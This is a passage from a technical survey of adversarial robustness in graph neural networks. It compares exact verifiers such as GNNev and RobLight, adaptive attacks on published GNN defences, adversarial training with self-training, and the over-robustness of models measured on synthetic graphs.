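| 0 | 1 | (0 + 2 + 3 − 3) / 4 = 0.5 | (1 + 3 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 3.25 |

The mean therefore lies between 0.5 and 3.25. Without the budget, the range would be −1.67 to 3.33, but reaching −1.67 takes four changes. A budget of five gives 21 splits to check.

GNNev already works with these splits, so it would be easy to let the user set separate limits on additions and removals. The verifier would check only the splits within those limits and replace the constraint on total changes with one constraint for each type of change. The published experiments don't test this.

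Liu and colleagues prove that their ranges for the maximum and the mean are exact for a single aggregation step. Over several layers the ranges become too wide, because each one may be based on a different edit. On Cora, with one removal allowed, the average range in a mean-aggregating model grew from 0.42 in the first layer to 4.17 in the second and 41.60 in the third. In a model that sums, it reached 91.94. Ranges this wide are often not enough to determine the label, so the solver still has to search.

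### Solving one layer at a time

The number of nodes involved usually grows quickly with each hop from the target, so GNNev adds the network's layers to the solver's problem one at a time. It starts with the last layer and the ranges of the values that feed into it. If no values within those ranges can flip the label, the node is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise it adds the constraints for the layer before and tries again. A flip found before all the layers are included may depend on values that no real graph produces, so GNNev counts a flip as an attack only once they are all included.

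For example, suppose the mean above were the target's margin. Within the budget, it can't fall below 0.5, so the solver would never need to examine the neighbours' own neighbours. If the solver used the range that ignores the budget, it would have to add another layer.

This approach mainly helps with robust nodes, since a node that isn't robust always needs every layer. In a mean-aggregating model with up to two removals, it was faster for 82% of the robust CiteSeer nodes, and their average time fell from 10.1 to 7.8 seconds.

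### GNNev and SCIP-MPNN on citation networks

To compare the two verifiers, Liu and colleagues trained three-layer models with 32 values per node in the hidden layers. They used sum aggregation and allowed only edge removals, because SCIP-MPNN supports nothing else for node classification. Each node was a separate task with one processor core and a 300-second limit. With up to two removals, GNNev solved every Cora task within 40 seconds and every CiteSeer task within 120 seconds.

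| Graph | Removals allowed | GNNev: solved | GNNev: average time | SCIP-MPNN: solved | SCIP-MPNN: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 2,708 | 5.1 s | 2,708 | 13.8 s |
| Cora | 2 | 2,708 | 5.1 s | 2,708 | 13.9 s |
| Cora | 10 | 2,708 | 8.1 s | 2,706 | 13.9 s |
| Cora | 50 | 2,708 | 7.8 s | 2,706 | 13.7 s |
| CiteSeer | 1 | 3,312 | 6.1 s | 3,308 | 9.6 s |
| CiteSeer | 2 | 3,312 | 6.8 s | 3,307 | 9.6 s |
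| CiteSeer | 10 | 3,308 | 9.5 s | 3,307 | 10.3 s |
| CiteSeer | 50 | 3,295 | 9.4 s | 3,305 | 10.4 s |

GNNev was clearly faster on Cora, but its lead on CiteSeer shrank as the budget grew. With 50 removals allowed, it left 17 CiteSeer nodes unsolved, compared with 7 for SCIP-MPNN. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 made little difference on Cora because these graphs are sparse, and GNNev proved 2,251 nodes robust at both budgets.

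These tasks were also easier than the one defined above, because SCIP-MPNN checks only whether one rival class, the next in the list, can overtake the predicted class. A node that passes may still flip to another class. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, the October 2025 paper that introduced RobLight, reports that in its four-layer models with one removal, 93% of the Cora nodes were robust against the single rival class, but only 79% were robust against all rival classes.

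The same paper warns of a bug in the version of SCIP-MPNN that uses Gurobi, a commercial solver. The bug can make the program certify a node as robust when an attack on it exists. Liu and colleagues used that version in their comparison, but the bug seems to have had little effect there, since both verifiers found the same number of robust Cora nodes at budgets of one, two and five.

### Is mean aggregation more vulnerable?

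Liu and colleagues then used GNNev to compare the three kinds of aggregation, this time against all rival classes. When edges were removed, models that average over neighbours were markedly less robust than the others on Cora, CiteSeer and the Amazon fraud-detection network. When edges were added, they were less robust on Amazon. Most nodes whose predicted class changed needed only a few edits. In one case that GNNev found on Amazon, adding a single edge made the model label a fraudulent node as legitimate.

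The RobLight results don't show the same gap. In its four-layer models on Cora, up to five removals could flip 46% of the nodes with either sum or mean aggregation, and 43% with maximum. On CiteSeer, all three figures were between 25% and 26%. The models in the two papers had different numbers of layers and were trained for different lengths of time, so the weakness of mean aggregation may depend on how the model was built and trained.

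### RobLight: a search without a general-purpose solver

RobLight replaces the mixed-integer solver with its own branch-and-bound search. Every fragile pair starts out undecided. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Leave all undecided pairs as they are in the clean graph and run the model. If the label is wrong, the search has found an attack.
2. Compute the range of every value over all the ways to decide the remaining pairs. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no attack exists in this branch.
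3. Otherwise, pick an undecided pair, preferably one close to the target. Search the case in which the attacker changes it, with one change fewer left in the budget, and the case in which the attacker leaves it alone.

The earlier averaging example, with a target at 0.2, neighbours at 0.6 and 0.4, and outsiders at −1, shows how this works. Suppose the attacker can make one change, either deleting one of the two existing edges or adding one particular edge to an outsider. If the ranges ignore the budget, the mean could fall as low as −0.40, so the first check is inconclusive. RobLight then splits on the outsider's edge. If the attacker adds it, the budget is used up and the mean is 0.05, so the label holds. If not, the mean can't fall below 0.2 even if both existing edges are deleted, so the label holds in this case too and the node is robust.

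In the worst case, the search still has to visit all 2^|F| graphs. The problem is coNP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some inputs. The proof builds a node whose neighbours carry the numbers s₁, …, sₙ and −t, and a GNN that changes the node's label only if the remaining numbers add up to zero. Finding an attack then means finding some of the sᵢ that add up to t, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

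In practice, the search usually skips most of the graphs. For a four-layer model with sum aggregation on Cora, the number of steps was roughly 2 to the power 0.29 × (|F| + 1), where |F| is the number of fragile edges. This formula gives about 3,800 steps for 40 fragile edges, compared with 2.2 trillion if the search skipped nothing. For 100 fragile edges, it gives more than 600 million.

### How fast RobLight is

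The RobLight experiments used four-layer models, allowed only edge removals, and limited each task to 300 seconds. The table covers all 2,708 Cora nodes at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, which makes 10,832 tasks for each kind of aggregation. The average times include only solved tasks.

| Aggregation | RobLight: solved | RobLight: average time | GNNev: solved | GNNev: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
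| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |
| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.6 s |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.0 s |

RobLight was about 100 times faster than GNNev for sum aggregation and solved nearly all the tasks that GNNev could not. RobLight's running time rose with the budget, from about 0.01 seconds for one removal to 0.85 seconds for ten. On the easier problem with a single rival class, SCIP-MPNN solved 8,912 of the Cora tasks and GNNev solved 7,509, although GNNev did better in the three-layer comparison.

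Taking the budget into account when computing ranges barely helped RobLight. But the test used a budget of ten, and the average Cora node has only two incoming edges, so the budget rarely restricted the edits possible at a single node.

RobLight is also fast enough to find the exact number of removals a node can withstand. With sum aggregation on Cora, 53% of nodes kept their label no matter which edges the attacker removed, and 21% flipped after a single removal. Of the nodes that could flip, 89% needed no more than three removals. Unlike MiBTack's edit counts, these are true minimums, though only for an attacker who can't add edges.

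The 21% is higher than the 14% that Chen and colleagues found when they tried each edge removal at the target of a GCN. RobLight also considers removals up to four hops from the target. The average node has about four edges in the undirected graph but only two incoming edges in the directed version, so each removal there takes away a larger share of its neighbours.

### Proofs that somebody else can check

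In a 2026 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev, but respond that RobLight handles only edge changes, while GNNev can also verify changes to node features. They add that RobLight can't produce a certificate, meaning a record of the proof that an independent program can check. Methods based on mixed-integer programming make such records possible.

This matters only when the verifier reports that a node is robust. If it reports an attack, anyone can run the model on the edited graph and see whether the label changes. A claim that no attack exists is much harder to confirm, and the bug in SCIP-MPNN shows that a verifier can get it wrong. The GNNev experiments don't independently check GNNev's proofs either. Comparing two verifiers' answers on the same nodes is a weaker safeguard, but it would catch some errors.

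### Additions are exact only within the fragile set

If the attacker can only remove edges, the problem stays small, because a verifier for a three-layer model needs only the target's three-hop neighbourhood. Added edges can bring any node in the graph into that neighbourhood. Hojny and colleagues left out additions for node classification because there would be too many graphs to search.

GNNev allows additions, but its answer is exact only for the fragile set it is given. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues randomly picked one new incoming edge for each node, so the set for Cora included only 2,708 of about 7.3 million possible additions. Within the time limit, GNNev solved every task on Cora, Amazon and Yelp (another fraud dataset). On CiteSeer with maximum aggregation, it left two tasks unsolved at a budget of one and 152 at a budget of ten.

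A proof of robustness under these conditions covers only one new edge at the target itself. If 100 of the roughly 2,700 possible new neighbours would flip the target's label, a random pick would include one of them less than 4% of the time. GNNev would usually report, correctly, that the target is robust for that fragile set, even though an attacker who could choose any neighbour could easily flip it. This gap probably affects many nodes, since most Cora nodes could be flipped by adding a single edge in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

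Verification soon requires much more computation as the fragile set grows. GNNev may need a variable for every ordered pair of nodes within reach of the target. That is at most 2,500 variables for a neighbourhood of 50 nodes, but 7.3 million if the attacker can add edges anywhere in Cora. Liu and colleagues describe this growth as a practical limitation. RobLight also supports edge additions, but its paper reports tests of them only for classifying whole molecules and proteins, on graphs that average 18 and 33 nodes.

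The defender's choice of fragile set therefore matters more for additions than for removals. If the attacker controls 30 known accounts and can link only those to the target, a fragile set of those 30 pairs lets the proof cover everything the attacker can do. Without such knowledge, the defender could list the few partners that Li and colleagues found attacks tend to choose. Those nodes would be a much harder test for the model than random ones, but the result would prove nothing about the rest of the graph.

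Model size also limits exact verification. According to the RobLight paper, no known tool reports exact results for GNNs with more than four layers and 32 values per node in the hidden layers. The RobLight and GNNev results are for GraphSAGE models and don't carry over to GCNs, which weight edges by degree and are used in most of the attack experiments.

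## Testing defences: attackers who know the defence, and models that remember the clean graph

Exact verifiers handle only small models, and many certificates cover only a few edits, so researchers usually support a proposed defence with attack experiments. Two common mistakes have made defences look stronger in these experiments than they are. Many researchers used attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Some also trained the defended model on a clean graph that contained the test nodes, then attacked those nodes at test time. A model can pass such a test by memorising the clean graph.

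### Seven defences out of 49 papers

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 49 papers that propose robust GNNs. Almost none had tested their models with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. The usual test is to attack an ordinary GCN and feed the edited graph to the defended model. Passing this test shows only that the defence blocks edits chosen for a different model.

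Of the 49 papers, 11 clean up the graph, 20 change how the model trains and 18 change the network itself. Mujkanovic and colleagues picked seven well-known defences from across these groups before running any experiments. They left out the ten papers on robust training, most of which train the model on attacked graphs, partly because the reported gains seemed to come from other tricks. The table shows how each of the seven works and how the attack adapts to it.

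| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with few words in common | Considers only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the large-scale patterns in the graph | Favours edges that survive this step |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph along with the weights | Before training, uses several models with different random starts |
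| GRAND | Trains on randomly deleted features and asks for consistent predictions | Needs special treatment only before training |
| GNNGuard | Cuts edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | Changes the filter so that gradients reach every candidate edge |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to features with high variance | Uses an ordinary gradient attack |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Gives less weight to neighbours far from the median | Measures distances to all nodes, so that missing edges have gradients too |

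The attacker uses these modified versions only to search for edits. The final test runs the complete, unmodified defence on the edited graph.

### Adapting an attack to SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN relies on the observation that Nettack mostly disturbs the fine detail of the adjacency matrix. Any symmetric matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

A = Σ λₖ vₖ vₖᵀ

where the vectors vₖ are its eigenvectors and the numbers λₖ its eigenvalues. SVD-GCN keeps the r patterns with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value (50 in these experiments) and drops the others. It then runs a GCN on this low-rank approximation.

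An unadapted Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that disappear in this step. Gradient attacks also struggle, because a small change to the graph can change the eigenvectors a lot and make the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the step with a simpler formula during the attack. If LR is the low-rank approximation and M is the matrix of edits, they used

LR(A + M) ≈ LR(A) + M ∘ W, with Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ) / 2

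where P is the sum of vₖvₖᵀ over the patterns that SVD-GCN keeps, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The value Pⱼⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at node j survives. The weights W depend only on the clean graph, so the attacker computes them once, and the gradients with respect to M are then well behaved.

Suppose a hub has edges to 25 nodes that have no other edges, and one more node has no edges. Two patterns describe this graph exactly, so setting r = 2 loses no information. The hub has P = 1, each of its neighbours has P = 0.04, and the isolated node has P = 0.

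| New edge | Weight W | Actual value after the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Between two of the hub's neighbours | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Between the hub and the isolated node | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The formula gives only half the true value in both cases, but it correctly predicts that the edge to the hub survives much better. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted Nettack by adding ln W to each edge's score. This lowers the score by 3.2 for the first edge in the example and by only 0.7 for the second.

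The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN linked nodes that already had many edges, whereas attacks on a GCN usually link to nodes with few. In an attack on the whole Cora ML test set, changing 2% of the edges lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the one on Jaccard-GCN.

SVD-GCN's developers had tried an adaptive attack of their own, but it did less damage, even though it could give any pair of nodes a fractional edge. Knowing the defence is therefore not enough to make an attack strong.

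### Single-node attacks at test time

For the single-node experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues used versions of Cora ML and Citeseer with 2,485 and 2,110 nodes. In each of five random splits, they chose 20 targets from each of six degree groups, ranging from nodes with one edge to nodes with 15–25 edges. The attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. At test time, the researchers tried Nettack, PGD, a one-step gradient attack and a greedy brute-force search, adapting them where necessary.

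The brute-force search tries every possible edge flip at the target or one of its neighbours, runs the defended model each time and keeps the most harmful flip. It repeats this until the predicted label changes or the budget runs out. For a target with four neighbours on Cora ML, each round tests 12,410 flips. Because the search runs the defended model directly, it needs no gradients and adapts to any defence. It was usually the strongest of the four attacks, although PGD or Nettack did better on some defences.

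For each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the strongest result from any attack at that budget or a smaller one. A larger budget therefore can't make the attacker look weaker, as it did for RL-S2V in the *Blackknife* experiments. They then plotted correctly labelled targets against budget and measured the area under the curve. A model scores well if it labels many targets correctly on the clean graph and keeps doing so as the budget grows.

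Robustness scores were on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN. This average covers attacks on single nodes and whole test sets, both before and after training. In the single-node experiments, most defences were little or no better than an undefended GCN, and attacks changed the predicted class of nearly every target within the maximum budget. When the attacker targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN.

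GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. The single-node results for Soft-Median-GDC may be too favourable, because the brute-force search was too slow to run on it.

Many of the defences withstood the original Nettack but not the adapted version. Letting Nettack use a defence's own weights instead of a surrogate's rarely helped. So for this attack, knowing which edges a defence filters out was more useful than knowing its exact weights. An attacker could learn a published defence's filtering rule without access to the trained model.

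The comparison with the GCN may still make the defences look better than they are. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, while the attacks on these defences were new, so stronger attacks could lower the defences' scores further. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the results, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the GCN and most of the defences for robustness.

### Edges removed and edges at high-degree nodes

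The adaptive attacks mostly added edges, as attacks on a GCN do, but used the most removals against GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. Both defences can reduce the influence of a suspicious new neighbour, but neither can restore a real edge that the attacker has cut. An experiment that allows only additions could therefore make these defences look stronger than they are. Removals mattered more for single targets than for whole test sets.

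The attacks also added different kinds of edges. Attacks on GNNGuard added edges between nodes with very similar features, which its filter lets through. Attacks on Jaccard-GCN linked nodes with some words in common, but these pairs were as likely to differ in class as the pairs linked in attacks on a GCN. Word overlap was therefore a poor guide to whether two papers had the same label.

When the budget was proportional to the target's degree, high-degree nodes were no harder to flip than low-degree ones. With a budget equal to the degree, for instance, attacks flipped about the same share of one-edge nodes as five-edge nodes. This fits Ngo and colleagues' finding that high-degree nodes do much better when every target faces the same number of edits.

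Mujkanovic and colleagues published their edited graphs so that others can quickly test new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them is weak evidence of robustness, because none was made to attack the new defence. In the whole-test-set experiments on Cora ML, the attack designed for a model was the most effective against it in 15 of 16 cases. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it.

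### Perfect robustness by remembering the graph

In these test-time experiments, the model trains on the same graph that the attacker later edits. Zügner and colleagues had already called such attacks unrealistic because a model of this kind would normally be retrained. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) also criticise this setting because a model can achieve perfect robustness in it without learning anything about attacks.

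Take any trained model f and build a new model g that stores the clean graph A. When g receives an edited graph A′, it ignores the edits and uses the stored copy:

g(A′) = f(A) for every allowed A′

No edge change can alter a prediction, so g makes exactly as many errors under attack as f makes on the clean graph. If err(f) is the error rate on the clean graph and adv(f) is the worst error rate over all allowed graphs, then

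adv(g) = err(f)

Every model has adv(f) ≥ err(f), because the attacker may choose to change nothing. So if f has the lowest possible clean error, no other model can do better under attack than g. The argument also holds for a single target, because g always gives it the label that f gave it on the clean graph.

If the graph never changes and the defender has a trusted copy, using that copy is a sensible defence, and there is little reason to run the model on an untrusted version. A test-time defence is useful when the graph changes legitimately, as new papers or customers are added, and an attacker can hide harmful changes among the legitimate ones. In that setting, a model that ignores every change also ignores the new papers or customers.

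The problem affects claims about defences more than claims about attacks. If an edit flips the label that a fixed GCN gives a node, the GCN is sensitive to that edit, whether or not the node was in the training graph. But if a defended model keeps the label, it may have memorised the node and might do much worse on a new one.

### How clean labels leak into training

No defence needs to store the graph explicitly for this to happen. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked graphs so that it learns to withstand similar attacks. For labelled nodes i with labels yᵢ, it solves

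minimise over θ: max over allowed A′ of Σ L( f(A′; θ)ᵢ, yᵢ )

In practice, each training round attacks the current model and then updates the weights on the edited graph.

Earlier researchers, including Xu and colleagues, combined this with self-training. They trained an ordinary model on the clean graph and used it to predict labels for all the unlabelled nodes. They then trained a new model on the true labels and the predicted ones. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the new model learns what the first model predicted for them on the clean graph.

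Gosch and colleagues found that most of the improvement in a GCN's robustness on Cora came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only a little more, and adversarial training alone could even make the GCN less robust. They found the same pattern with other models, at different attack strengths and on Citeseer.

They also trained a more flexible model, GPRGNN, which computes

Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H )

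Here H is the output of an ordinary neural network that processes each node's features separately, and training sets the numbers γ₀ to γ₁₀. The term with γₖ brings in information from up to k hops away. If only γ₀ is nonzero, the model ignores the edges. A GCN can't do this, because every layer averages over neighbours.

With self-training and a very strong attacker during training, GPRGNN became almost perfectly robust on Cora. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack with a budget equal to the number of edges. The most damaging attack tried at that budget lowered accuracy only to 80.6%. The model had learned to match each node's features to the label predicted by the first model in self-training, so it hardly needed the edges at test time.

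A model that ignores the edges is always protected against edge attacks, but it is usually less accurate. Here the model kept its high accuracy because the first model had already used the clean edges to label the test nodes. The model would have had no such label for a new node.

### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues therefore moved to inductive learning, leaving the validation and test nodes out of the training graph. At test time, they add the new nodes and their edges before the attacker edits the graph. The model was not trained on the clean version of this larger graph, so memorising the training graph no longer guarantees perfect robustness. Self-training is also legitimate here, because it predicts labels only for nodes in the training graph.

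They attacked with PR-BCD and with LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node. On all but the largest graph, the local limit was half a node's degree, rounded down, and both added and removed edges counted towards it. Both attacks used the gradients of the defended model itself, so they were adaptive.

The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen nodes after an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget. The last column shows results for self-training combined with adversarial training on LR-BCD attacks.

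| Graph | Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GCN | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| Citeseer | GPRGNN | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Cora | GCN | 47.9 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 48.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |

Adversarial training clearly helped GPRGNN on Citeseer and Cora-ML. On Cora, it added 2.4 points over self-training, which is about the size of the standard error. For GCNs, it added one to four points. Even for GPRGNN, self-training alone accounts for about 50% to 70% of the total gain.

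The robust models did not always lose accuracy on clean graphs. On Citeseer, the adversarially trained GPRGNN labelled 73.7% of unseen nodes correctly before the attack, compared with 72.0% for an ordinary GCN. After the attack, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 61.5% for Soft-Median-GDC. On Squirrel, where edges often join nodes with different labels, it was less accurate than the GCN on the clean graph (37.8% compared with 42.0%) but much more accurate under attack (33.8% compared with 15.8%).

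The attack used in training also affected the result. On Citeseer, the GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD attacks scored 70.1% against LR-BCD but 60.9% against PR-BCD. The one trained on PR-BCD attacks scored 68.5% against LR-BCD and 64.3% against PR-BCD. On a small social network, training without local limits produced a GPRGNN that made almost no use of the edges, while training with them produced one that still used the graph. A defender who trains against an unrealistically strong attacker may therefore get a robust model that makes little use of the edges.

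### What these gains mean for one target

Gosch and colleagues attacked whole test sets, so these accuracies don't show how often an attacker could change the prediction for one chosen node. A 25% budget allows one changed edge for every eight connections at the test nodes, with an edge between two test nodes counted twice. A test node with four edges therefore faces between half a change and one change on average, depending on how many of the changed edges join two test nodes. An attacker targeting only that node could make two changes there under the same local limit, so the accuracies probably overstate robustness against such an attacker.

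Certificates for single nodes give a more direct answer. Gosch and colleagues applied the sparsity-aware smoothing of Bojchevski and colleagues to the Citeseer models, deleting each edge with probability 0.6 and adding each missing one with probability 0.01. The table gives the smoothed model's clean accuracy in per cent and its certified accuracy against three additions or five removals.

| Base model | Correct on the clean graph | Certified: 3 additions | Certified: 5 removals |
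|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training on LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |

The certificates cover nearly every correct prediction of the adversarially trained GPRGNN. This is strong evidence of robustness to single-node attacks within these separate budgets, but only for the smoothed model.

The ordinary GCN is a weak baseline because it does badly even before an attack. With this much noise, most nodes have far more random neighbours than real ones, so a model that relies less on neighbours performs better and also gets better certificates. The gap between the models therefore reflects tolerance of random edges as well as resistance to an attacker.

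### The May 2026 benchmark

Comparisons between attacks have also been unfair because researchers often tested a new attack under better conditions than its competitors, or used settings and data splits that favoured it. The benchmark of Ngo and colleagues addresses this by tuning every victim and surrogate model on clean validation data over the same range of settings. It repeats each test on five data splits, with three training runs per split and 50 targets per run, so each reported rate covers 750 attacks. In total, Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments, covering seven attacks and both undefended and defended models.

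They conclude that the choice of target nodes and how the victim model is trained can completely change how effective attacks appear. The results for GNNGuard show how much the attacker's knowledge matters too. The table gives the percentage of targets mislabelled at test time after one edit. The simple baseline chooses edges by degree and features, and the PR-BCD attack here uses a surrogate.

| Attack | Cora: GCN | Cora: GNNGuard | Citeseer: GCN | Citeseer: GNNGuard |
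|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 34.5 | 3.1 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 4.7 |

GNNGuard looks like a very good defence here, but the optimised attacks had almost no advantage over the simple baseline on it, and the remaining differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On the GCN, the same attacks did about twice as well as the baseline. They probably lose this advantage on GNNGuard because they choose edges to dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard cuts.

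Ngo and colleagues deliberately study attackers and defenders who don't know each other's methods, and they exclude attacks designed around a particular defence from their benchmark. The low rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know that GNNGuard is in use, or doesn't adapt to it, so they don't contradict the 2022 experiments by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

The benchmark includes a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly, and its results differ only slightly from those of the surrogate version. This is weak evidence that the defences are robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to modify GNNGuard's filter so that gradients would reach every candidate edge, so a standard gradient attack may miss harmful edits even when it has access to the model.

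The benchmark is also transductive, so Gosch and colleagues' objection applies to its test-time results. It doesn't apply to the results after retraining, because the model then learns from the edited graph. On Cora, one edit made the retrained GNNGuard mislabel 6.9% to 10.3% of the targets, only slightly more than at test time.

### The separation principle covers features only

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, from October 2026, gives a formula for the most damaging change to node features in a simplified GCN without ReLU. The change is the product of one factor that depends only on the graph and another that depends only on the model's weights. In single-node tests on Cora, changing five features flipped 23.0% of the targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack. The paper leaves edge changes for future work, so these results don't show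 how robust a node is to an edge attack.

It also proposes a form of adversarial training based on the formula. On Cora, this training raised a GCN's accuracy under the paper's own whole-graph feature attack from 16.0% to 41.3%. The paper acknowledges that it did not test the defence against adaptive attacks that change features in other directions.

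## Does the node's true label survive the edit?

Attack experiments count a changed prediction as an error, which assumes that the correct label stays the same after the edit. With images, a person can compare the two versions and check. A graph with thousands of nodes is too large to inspect this way, and a budget of the target's degree plus two lets an attacker replace the target's whole neighbourhood. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (a separate paper from the one on adversarial training), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how often edits of common sizes change the correct label, using synthetic graphs for which they could compute that label.

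### Graphs with a known right answer

The synthetic graphs come from a contextual stochastic block model, which builds a graph in three steps:

1. Give each node one of two classes by a coin flip.
2. Draw its features from a bell curve centred on the mean of its class.
3. Join each pair of nodes with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they don't.

In a graph of 1,000 nodes, the average node has 3.9 edges, 3.2 of them to nodes of its own class, which matches Cora. K sets the distance between the two class means, in standard deviations. At K = 0.1 the features are almost useless for predicting the class, and at K = 5 they nearly determine it. For each K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs and tested 1,000 new nodes on each, adding them one at a time.

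Anyone who knows these three steps can calculate how probable each class is for a new node, given its features, its edges and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. Gosch and colleagues count an edit as changing the right answer if it changes the Bayes classifier's choice. They then compare a model with the Bayes classifier on nodes where the two agree before the edit.

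| After the edit | Right answer unchanged | Right answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction unchanged | Correct | Over-robust |
| Model's prediction changed | Adversarial example | Correct, with two classes |

A model is over-robust when it keeps its prediction after an edit has changed the node's true label. An ordinary attack experiment counts this as a success for the model and the bottom-right case as a failure. A classifier that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever an allowed edit changes the true label of a node it had labelled correctly.

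### How the evidence shifts as edges are added

Let s be the number of the target's neighbours in its original class and o the number in the other class. If the two classes are equally large, the log-odds in favour of the original class are

F + w(s − o), with w = ln( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ) = 1.44

where F is the evidence from the target's own features. For nodes of the original class, F averages K²/2 with a standard deviation of K. Suppose K = 1, F has its average value of 0.5, and the target has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other.

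| Edges added to the other class | Log-odds | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | −0.94 | 28% |
| 6 | −5.26 | 0.5% |

The node's true label changes when the third edge is added. A GNN that changes its prediction after only one or two additions has made an error, while one that keeps its original prediction after three is over-robust. Nettack's budget for this target is six edge changes.

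Removing an edge between the target and a node of its own class also shifts the log-odds by 1.44, so three such removals change the correct label. Gosch and colleagues prove that, on these graphs, these removals are as effective as adding edges to the other class, and that no other edge changes at the target can change the correct label in fewer edits. In tests of trained GCNs, however, additions and removals differ greatly in effect. A shared budget for both therefore suits the question of whether the correct label changes better than the question of what fools a GCN.

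A target with few edges has little evidence from its neighbours about its class, so a few edits can outweigh it. If its only neighbour shares its class and F = 0.5, the log-odds are 1.94, and two added edges change the right answer. If F is slightly negative, one added edge is enough. Gosch and colleagues report that one or two insertions often change the right answer for low-degree nodes. The average number of edits needed rises linearly with degree and rarely exceeds the degree when K is 3 or less.

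### What common budgets allow

To measure this across all test nodes, Gosch and colleagues used each budget to add edges from the target to nodes of the other class. The first two rows of the table show the Bayes classifier's accuracy before and after adding these edges. The other rows show the percentage of nodes whose right answer changed.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
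| Accuracy, features only | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy, features and edges | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| 1 edge | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Target's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Target's degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The formula explains the last row. After the attacker adds two more edges than the target originally had, neighbours from the other class outnumber those from the target's own class by at least two, whatever the target's original degree. The edges then favour the other class by odds of at least 18 to 1. Only unusually strong features can outweigh them, and at K = 1 fewer than 1% of nodes have such features.

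The largest budget of Mujkanovic and colleagues, twice the target's degree, allows at least as many changes for every node with two or more edges. A global budget can allow even more changes at a single node. Gosch and colleagues point out that 5% of Cora's edges is 263 changes, and without a local limit an attacker could make all of them at one node.

Nettack's near-total success with a budget of the node's degree plus two is therefore weak evidence that the GCN made errors, because on graphs like these the right answer would usually have changed too. Single edits give much stronger evidence. In the exhaustive test on Cora, one added edge flipped the prediction for about 80% of nodes, while in the synthetic graphs one edge changed the right answer for no more than about 15% of nodes, even with almost uninformative features. Cora has seven classes and may not follow the same rules, but the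 gap is wide enough that most of those flips are probably real errors.

### Models that hold on too long

Gosch and colleagues measure a model's robustness by the number of edits it withstands, divided by the target's degree. They also calculate what share of this robustness lies beyond the point where the right answer changes. In the worked example, the model withstands four additions but should have changed its prediction for two of them, so half its measured robustness at that node is over-robustness.

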